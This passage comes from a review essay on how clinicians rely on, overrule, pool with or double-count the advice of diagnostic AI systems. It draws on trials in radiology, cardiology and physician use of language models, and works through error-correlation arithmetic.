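The radiologist alone would get 70 right and the software alone 80. Together they get 78, which is augmentation because it is better than the radiologist alone, but not synergy because it is worse than the software alone. With perfect reliance, she would always side with whichever of them was right, and the pair would get 90.

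She correctly switches in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%, and holds firm in 4 of 10, or 40%. If *s* is the first rate and *h* the second, the pair gets 60 + 20*s* + 10*h* scans right. The pair beats the software alone only if *h* exceeds 2 − 2*s*. At her present rate of correct switching, she would have to hold firm in more than 60% of the cases where she was right.

Her final answers match the software's on 90 of the 100 scans. She rejected its answer on the other ten and was right on only four of them, so she would have got two more scans right by accepting every answer. She therefore relied on the software slightly too little, even though such high agreement might look like blind acceptance. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes the related point that judging whether reliance is appropriate requires considering how accurate the person and the machine each are.

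The table simplifies real cases. When a question has more than two possible answers, discussion can lead to one that neither the people nor the AI gave at first. In the quiz tournament, teams found the correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither had it at first. The two rates also give a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall. Researchers can calculate the rates only if people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and committing first may change how people use the advice.

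In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fails to capture when it is useful to clinicians. This is a reason to measure other outcomes as well, but someone deciding whether to install a diagnostic system still needs to know how often doctors miss its errors.

### Following wrong advice

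Researchers can study when people rely on a machine by planting errors in its advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings of how suspicious each scan was, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among very experienced radiologists than among inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

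These drops are large, but they overstate how much worse wrong advice is than no advice, because correct suggestions helped readers, which accounts for part of each drop. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than a hospital would probably accept, which could have made readers more suspicious or more confused than they would be at work.

Language models give doctors longer and more fluent advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effects of such advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations,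 and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

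Only half the cases in the second group contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered performance by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The label "automation bias" may not fit, because wrong information may mislead people whatever its source. A physician might have made the same mistakes after reading a bad textbook or listening to a mistaken colleague. The trial can't rule this out, since no group received the same errors attributed to a person. It also had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than no advice.

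The objection is convincing as a point about psychology. If people treat advice the same way whether it comes from a person or a machine, courses that warn doctors about AI in particular may miss the problem. The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to install the system, because a program with a systematic fault can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it, and the trial suggests that many would not catch it.

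### When a reliable system starts to fail

The doctors in these experiments used a system whose errors came at a fairly steady rate. But a system that was reliable when a hospital bought it can get worse, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the hospital's patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice.

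The researchers recruited 48 participants in Germany and described them all as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were junior doctors still in training and 11 were experienced. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with pictures of the sound, and classified every one as normal or abnormal. They had a recommendation from an AI system, which they were led to believe had been 96% accurate in tests.

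The researchers had in fact set the recommendations by hand. The system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired the sounds with pictures from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to enter their own classification first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. The researchers expected this second arrangement, called cognitive forcing, to help people reject bad advice.

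Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the first set, they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time, so their corrections introduced more errors than they fixed. In the other three sets, they did better than the system but worse than unaided people. The unaided figures come from the first classifications of the cognitive forcing group, whose accuracy stayed roughly level throughout. These participants could still tell a normal heart from an abnormal one by ear, but they often gave up a correct answer when the system disagreed.

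Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though all its recommendations were wrong by the end.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. The group that answered first lost confidence in their unaided classifications, even though these were as accurate as before, and this happened sooner than their loss of trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's stated accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement when the system disagreed with them. This fits Lee and See's account, in which trust can depend on a machine's reputation as well as its performance.

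Cognitive forcing brought no overall benefit. In the last set, the group that had to answer before seeing the recommendation got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw it first. This doesn't show that forcing does harm, because chance could plausibly explain the 12.5-point gap. Scores varied widely, giving the gap a standard error of about seven points.

The experiment is a severe test and in some respects unrealistic. The system went from good to always wrong within 40 recordings, and every participant went through the four sets in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Because of the mismatched pictures, we can't tell how much of the result in the last set came from the bad advice. Participants also had no patient to examine, and 22 of the 48 reported no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to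 their results, but the group included only 11 experienced doctors, so the evidence for this is weak.

The study also didn't show participants the right diagnosis, so they could detect the decline only from how often they disagreed with the system. Doctors often have the same problem at work. A hospital can spot faults more easily because it can compare thousands of recommendations with later test results. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor these systems too, rather than leave the job entirely to doctors who are treating patients under time pressure.

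### Making people think first

Earlier experiments had made cognitive forcing look more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with simpler displays that gave the AI's advice and an explanation. The forcing designs reduced overreliance among the 199 participants. People liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for anyone who wants busy staff to use them.

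The studies differ in ways that might explain the conflict. In the heart-sound experiment, even the participants who saw the recommendation first had to listen to a recording and classify it. They may have been thinking about the case almost as much as the others, in which case forcing would have added little. Buçinca and colleagues also measured overreliance specifically, whereas the main result of Schlicker and colleagues was overall accuracy. A procedure that makes people reject more wrong advice may not improve overall accuracy if it also makes them reject more correct advice.

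The quiz tournament shows how the second problem could arise. Teams answered each question before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Committing to an answer may make people more willing to accept suggestions that confirm it. No teams saw the AIs' answers first, however, so the tournament can't show that the commitment caused this.

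Schlicker and colleagues point out that forcing doctors to make their own assessment could also help them keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time. On present evidence, a hospital could reasonably adopt forcing for that purpose, but shouldn't count on it to detect a failing system.

### Ignoring good advice

Rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) found an example among cardiologists. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and severe cases can be fatal without treatment. Cardiologists usually diagnose it from an ultrasound scan. The hardest cases to recognise are low-gradient ones, in which the valve is very narrow but the pressure difference across it is not high.

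Independent experts chose 100 scans with severe stenosis and 100 without. Five cardiologists at a hospital in Arkansas read all 200 twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without the output of a program called EchoSolv AS. The program works from the scan's measurements and does not analyse the images. It flagged all 100 severe cases, but also 18 of the 50 moderate cases in the other group.

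| Result | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases that cardiologists identified | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Low-gradient severe cases that they identified | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Average reading time | 5.97 minutes | 4.53 minutes |

The study's main measure was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating severe cases from the rest. With the program's help, the cardiologists' score rose from 0.865 to 0.883, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .064). They still missed about 16% of severe cases, although the program had flagged every one of them. Overall, the program helped them catch only about a fifth of the cases they had been missing.

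Playford and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of trust and to settled reporting habits. They also report a significant improvement (p = .005) after excluding one cardiologist whose accuracy had not improved. That result deserves little weight, because leaving out a reader the program didn't help makes the program look better almost by definition. The maker of EchoSolv AS sponsored the study, employs one of the researchers, and paid consulting fees to two others.

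The cardiologists may have had good reasons to hesitate. By the experts' classification, 18 of the program's 118 flags were wrong, although Playford and colleagues argue that those patients had signs of heart damage and may also need attention. An ultrasound scan alone can't always settle whether a low-gradient case is severe, so a careful doctor might order another test instead of writing "severe". The cardiologists' decisions about whom to refer for further investigation improved significantly with the program, so its effect on what they wanted to do next was clearer than its effect on their written diagnoses. This supports Sivaraman and colleagues' complaint about judging clinical AI only on the AI's own task.

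Advice can also go unused because nobody asks for it. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the TRICORDER trial, which randomly assigned 205 UK general practices to receive an AI stethoscope or to carry on as usual. The device records heart sounds and the heart's electrical activity for 15 seconds, and its algorithms check for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease.

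After a year, practices with the AI stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than the other practices (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had used it for 12,725 examinations, fewer than two per 100 registered patients. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

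This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, but distrust may have contributed little to it. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Emily Medcalf of Imperial College London quotes Kelshiker as saying that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with their electronic records. False alarms could also have reduced use, since two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it.

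Patients whom doctors did examine with the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices, and 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Early news reports featured these more favorable figures. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explained that the trial assigned practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched those patients with others. The researchers could obtain the necessary records for only about half of the patients examined.

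The stethoscope may well help when doctors use it, but the randomised comparison shows only that supplying it with training did not increase diagnoses. Measuring how often people correctly switch to the machine's advice, or how often they hold to their own judgement, would not have revealed that doctors weren't using the stethoscope, because both rates cover only cases where someone has seen the advice.

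### Helping people tell good advice from bad

Designers try to improve calibration by showing how confident the system is, explaining its answers or telling users about its limitations. A confidence display helps only if it is informative when the person and the machine disagree, because that is when the person needs it. Gor and colleagues found that in the quiz tournament, using the AI's stated confidence to choose an answer in such cases did little better than chance.

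Explanations had mixed effects in the tournament. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, which players can check. But they also trusted superficial features, such as quotations, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. An explanation can therefore make wrong advice more persuasive.

Ventura and colleagues tested the effect of telling people about a system's limitations in their skin-lesion experiment. Each participant received one of five introductions to the system before judging 15 predictions. Some saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

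The examples made little difference. The warning about limitations brought participants' judgements of individual predictions closer to the system's real performance on some measures but not on others, and it didn't affect their general trust in the system. The particular predictions each person happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched performance, and the introduction added about 3%. The participants were members of the public who rated predictions without having to act on them, so the effect on a doctor's decisions could differ.

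People respond to errors they see, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that draws diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

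Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants had good reason to bid less, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But their bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents, whereas they would have fallen to 15 if participants had discounted each value by the same proportion. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had low resolution. Whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks also made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more.

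Warning doctors about the specific case at hand may work better than giving them general information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It involved 72 physicians with AI training and six cases, with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score and the light were based on ratings by three language models from different families.

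Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result among these attempts at calibration, because the trial measured physicians' diagnostic reasoning rather than just their opinions of the system. But the trial can't show which cue helped. The general accuracy figure may have helped little, because a similar figure may have misled participants in the heart-sound experiment.

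The traffic light nudges the physician and also gives a second opinion from three other models. Those models probably had a good chance of spotting the errors that researchers planted in ChatGPT's advice, but they may do worse on its natural errors, because language models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes. If all four models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A hospital should test the light on natural errors before relying on it.

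Feedback could help people learn when to trust a system. Quiz teams saw how their AI teammates performed, and the share of wrong answers on questions they discussed fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants whether the skin-lesion predictions were correct, and found no improvement in calibration over 15 cases. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that feedback explains their different results, but it is hard to see how anyone could calibrate their trust without it.

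Even with feedback, the quiz teams made 73% of their decisions to mute an AI teammate later than would have been best, often after the AI had already lost them points. Radiologists have a harder task, because if they dismiss a correct warning about a mammogram, they may not find out until the cancer causes symptoms, and by then the patient may have gone to another hospital.

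## When a person and a machine make fewer errors together

A radiologist's skill at judging the software's advice helps only when she and the software disagree. If both overlook a tumour, she has no warning to assess, and the patient gets a false all-clear. A second reader can catch only what the first one missed, so two mediocre readers who make errors on different scans can protect patients better than two good readers who make errors on the same scans.

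### The chance that both miss

Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers, the radiologist misses 20%, and the hospital recalls a woman if either flags her scan. The hospital then misses a cancer only when both do. If their misses are independent, the hospital misses 10% of 20% of cancers, or 2%.

The radiologist's and the software's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for either to detect. If the software misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist misses 70% of those, together they miss 7%.

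| Out of 1,000 cancers | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 20 | 70 |
| Only the software misses | 80 | 30 |
| Only the radiologist misses | 180 | 130 |
| Neither misses | 720 | 770 |

In both columns the software misses 100 cancers and the radiologist misses 200. Testing each separately would give identical results for the two hospitals, yet one hospital misses three and a half times as many cancers as the other.

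If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation of misses, the probability *P* that both miss is

*P* = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The term *ab* is the probability that both miss a case if their misses are independent. The rest is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two fail together than they would by chance. In the example, the square root is 0.12 and *P* is 0.05 above *ab*, so *r* is about 0.42. With these miss rates, *r* can't exceed 0.67, the value at which the radiologist misses everything the software misses and the pair does no better than the software alone.

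Statisticians who study medical tests have long used this arithmetic. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* calculates the chance that two tests both miss a case as the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, and *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* shows how to convert that covariance into a correlation. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* states that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first missed.

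Studies of people and AI rarely report *r*, but some publish enough detail to calculate it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tabulated seven clinical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and then decided. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel with a real AI tool. The doctors' first answers were wrong 23% of the time and the tool's 27%. Both were wrong 13% of the time, about twice the 6% that independence would predict, which makes the correlation roughly 0.36. (These errors include false alarms as well as misses.)

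Five of the other six studies used a simulated AI system. In two of those five, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.35 for heart traces and 0.04 for knee scans. Experimenters who invent a machine's answers also decide, perhaps without noticing, how much its errors overlap with people's. A hospital can therefore learn little about a product it is considering buying from a low correlation in such a study.

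Recalling every woman flagged by either the software or the radiologist catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of healthy women and the radiologist wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, 14.5% of healthy women get a needless recall. If both flag 3% of healthy women, the figure falls to 12%, because more of the false alarms fall on the same women. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) explains that correlation has the opposite effects when a hospital recalls only women flagged by both.

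| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if correlated | False alarms if independent | False alarms if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall if either flags the scan | 2% | 7% | 14.5% | 12% |
| Recall only if both flag it | 28% | 23% | 0.5% | 3% |

A hospital that recalls a woman when either the radiologist or the software flags her should want the two to miss different cancers but wrongly flag the same healthy women, though it may get neither. If 60 of 10,000 women had cancer and the errors were independent, adding the radiologist to the software would find about five more cancers and cause about 940 more needless recalls. With correlated errors, it would find fewer than two more cancers and cause about 700 more needless recalls.

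### What the experiments found

The arithmetic shows what a pair could achieve if every alarm counted. In practice, a person usually sees the machine's answer and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, each comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

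| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person tended to make the result worse.

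One set of experiments changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either scored alone.

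Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible but untested, and a simpler explanation may account for part of the effect. Someone who answers two-choice questions correctly 55% of the time is barely better than chance, so she has little to contribute however well she weighs the advice.

Neither explanations of the AI's answer nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference, but the kind of task did. Pairs showed a loss on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and a gain on creating things such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Most safety-critical work consists of decisions, so the figure for decisions is the relevant one. The augmentation figure may also be somewhat too high, because the published results showed signs of a bias towards studies in which AI helped people.

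All these experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and few involved AI that writes text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation was 0.53, and synergy was −0.35 in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone. Newer AI has not solved the problem, though the confidence intervals overlap with the earlier ones, so these results don't show that pairs have become worse.

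Two findings did change. Explanations were now associated with greater augmentation, and giving the person and the AI separate parts of the task was associated with both greater augmentation and better synergy. The earlier analysis had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Neither result proves cause and effect, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The update also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each step of the automated process.

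An average of −0.35 doesn't rule out individual successes. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the model alone and people without it. All three arrangements also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. Ordering stock is very different from reading scans, but the result shows that adding a person doesn't always make performance worse.

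### Settling disagreements

Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly when a person and a machine achieve synergy, meaning that together they make fewer errors than either would alone. Assuming they keep any answer they agree on, they achieve synergy if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when she overrules the machine, and the machine is right more often than wrong when she defers to it.

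In the knee-scan study, radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the simulated AI 80%, and the pair 77%. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they rarely deferred to it. In the cases where they did, the AI was right in 46 and wrong in 21. They overruled it in 440 cases and were right in only 202, which is why the pair did not outperform the AI alone.

The endoscopists with the real AI tool met both conditions. They were right in 954 of the 1,205 cases in which they overruled it, and the tool was right in 827 of the 1,367 in which they deferred to it. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, even though the tool alone was only 73% accurate and shared many of their errors. An error correlation of 0.36 reduces the possible gain but does not eliminate it.

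Only three of the seven studies showed synergy. In those three, the doctors started out slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four, the AI started ahead. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit a different explanation better. In all four failures, doctors still overruled the AI, and they were wrong to do so more often than they were right. When the machine is more accurate than the doctor, it is right in most disagreements, so a doctor who sticks to her own answer as often as before will more often be sticking to a mistake.

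### Pooling separate judgements

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to showing a person the machine's answer: combining the person's and the machine's separate answers by a fixed rule, or sending each case to just one of them. Combining answers by a rule doesn't require anyone to judge the machine's advice, but it does require the person and the machine to be reasonably good at the task and to make different errors.

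Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. Physicians had already given 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Software then matched different names for the same disease and added up the points for each diagnosis. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, multiplied by a weight based on that source's accuracy on other cases.

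One physician and one model together did better than either alone, and adding more physicians improved the result further. Physicians helped even though four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five models together beat 85% of physicians.

The physicians helped because they and the models missed partly different cases. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those. Their misses still overlapped, since a physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases but in 62% to 70% of the cases a model had missed. Pooling helped even though this rate was close to the 70% in the mammogram example.

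Pooling has another advantage on open-ended questions. A patient has one correct diagnosis but thousands of possible wrong ones, so when a physician and a model are both wrong, they often name different diseases. Wrong votes are therefore often split, while correct votes all go to the same diagnosis. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a radiologist should recall a woman, any two judges who are wrong give the same answer, so pooling should help less. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development notes in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that the finding applies particularly to complex questions with many possible answers.

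No physician in this study worked with a model, since the groups existed only in the analysis. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models are also several generations old. A stronger model would miss fewer cases, and these data don't show whether a physician would still have the right answer for a third of the cases it missed.

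*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) directly compares pooling with advice. In its pooling scheme, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this scheme on ten existing datasets, including skin lesions, bowel examinations, faked videos and hotel reviews. On all ten, it was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

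| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who had already decided on an answer mostly kept it, whether the AI was right or wrong. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI more often, which improved accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time.

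When the AI was wrong (the second row of the table), the scheme did about 12 points worse than people with advice, which should worry anyone responsible for safety. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer less than half the time, which suggests that the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody checks the case again. If a hospital's software developed a fault, accuracy would fall more under this scheme than under ordinary advice.

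The scheme also takes more labor, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and some of its advantage may come from adding that person. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on hotel reviews, where people alone scored 51%, so the tiebreaker was close to guessing and could add little.

AI advice may also make people's errors more alike. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who differed widely in skill were all between 47% and 50% accurate on the rarest diseases with an AI's help. This benefited the weaker doctors, but if the group scored alike because everyone was following the same system, a second opinion from another assisted doctor would add little.

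### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who sees the machine's answer has to work out how much of it is new information. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to three to one, or 75%. The software, which has analysed the same shadow, also reports 75%. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she triples the odds again to nine to one, or 90%. She should have stayed at 75%, because the report reflects a shadow she had already taken into account. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

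In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether 227 professional radiologists made fewer errors with help from AI. Each radiologist estimated the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimates, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

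The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their error by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, but worsened the performance of those who had been highly confident that there was no abnormality.

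Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists had revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own. Giving it too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains something. But a radiologist who assumes the estimates are independent counts the shared evidence twice, which can carry her past the right answer and change a correct decision into a wrong one.

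The experiment is a limited guide to current products. The AI was an academic system first published in 2019, and the five specialists whose agreement defined the right answer could still be wrong about a patient. But the radiologists tested were professionals and performed about as well as the hospital staff who had originally read the same X-rays, and the main results held up under several other definitions of the right answer.

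Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned the idea into a general model. Its inputs are how much evidence the person and the machine each have, what share of the machine's evidence the person already holds, how well she allows for that overlap, and how much weight she gives the machine. For a worker who is right 76% of the time alone, gives the machine full weight and ignores the overlap, the model's formulas give these results.

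| Share of the machine's evidence she already has | She does best alone | The pair does best | The machine does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never | If the machine is right up to 82% of the time | Above 82% |
| 90% | If the machine is right less than 74% of the time | From 74% to 77% | Above 77% |

When the person and the machine have 90% overlap in their evidence, there is hardly any range in which working together helps. Modestly improving a weak machine can even lower the person's accuracy, because she then has more shared evidence to count twice. Trusting the machine less can protect her then, which complicates the usual advice to match trust to a machine's reliability.

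Kong and colleagues applied the model to an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Workers scored 61% alone. With GPT-4o's answers they scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o scored 88.4% on its own. With answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they scored about 79%, as did Llama on its own.

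The main problem was that the workers gave the AI's answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. Double-counting mattered less, because the workers already held only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, and the data ruled out that they ignored this overlap completely. In a simulation, a rule that weighed the answers properly raised the GPT-4o pairs to 87.7% but made the Llama pairs slightly worse.

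Both studies found that people gave the AI too little weight. Correlation neglect seems to matter more where person and machine examine the same picture, as in radiology, than where they reach an answer in different ways. So a developer could help radiologists by training software to find what they tend to overlook, even if the software became no more accurate.

### When the machine should work alone

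On accuracy alone, a machine should decide without a person when it is clearly better at the task and the person cannot spot its errors or add information it lacks. GPT-4o and the quiz workers came close to meeting these conditions. The radiologists' case was different because they had the clinical history, which the AI had never seen.

The best arrangement can differ from patient to patient. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case, allowing for the cost of a radiologist's time. Under that assignment, most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its estimate, and few went to a radiologist with AI help. Many more would have gone to assisted radiologists if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own information, so training might change which assignment is best.

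A system that assigns each case to either the person or the machine has to identify which is the better judge of it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that it can't fully do this when the person uses information the system lacks. For example, a doctor who notices that a patient looks grey and breathless may be the better judge of that case, but software that receives only the X-ray can't detect this.

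Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of safety. In the screening example with independent errors, recalling only women whom both judges flag would give the right answer for 99.3% of the 10,000 women but miss 17 of the 60 cancers. Recalling women whom either judge flags would be right for only 86% but miss just one cancer. Accuracy mostly reflects the results for the 9,940 women without cancer.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping people in a process that a machine performs more accurately, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. A hospital can check whether its radiologists do this. For example, software alone might make 300 errors in 10,000 scans, including 30 missed cancers, while software with a radiologist makes 350 errors, including 15 missed cancers. The pair is less accurate overall, but it catches 15 more cancers and makes 65 more needless recalls. It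 is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about four times as bad as a needless recall.

Most of these experiments also don't show whether radiologists keep their skill after years of software handling the easy scans, or how a radiologist and software perform together when the patients change over time and the software's old accuracy figure no longer holds. A system that is better on average can still repeat one mistake on every patient of a certain kind. A hospital that lets software clear scans alone would need another way to catch such mistakes, such as having radiologists reread a random sample without seeing the software's result.

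## How the order of work changes which errors occur

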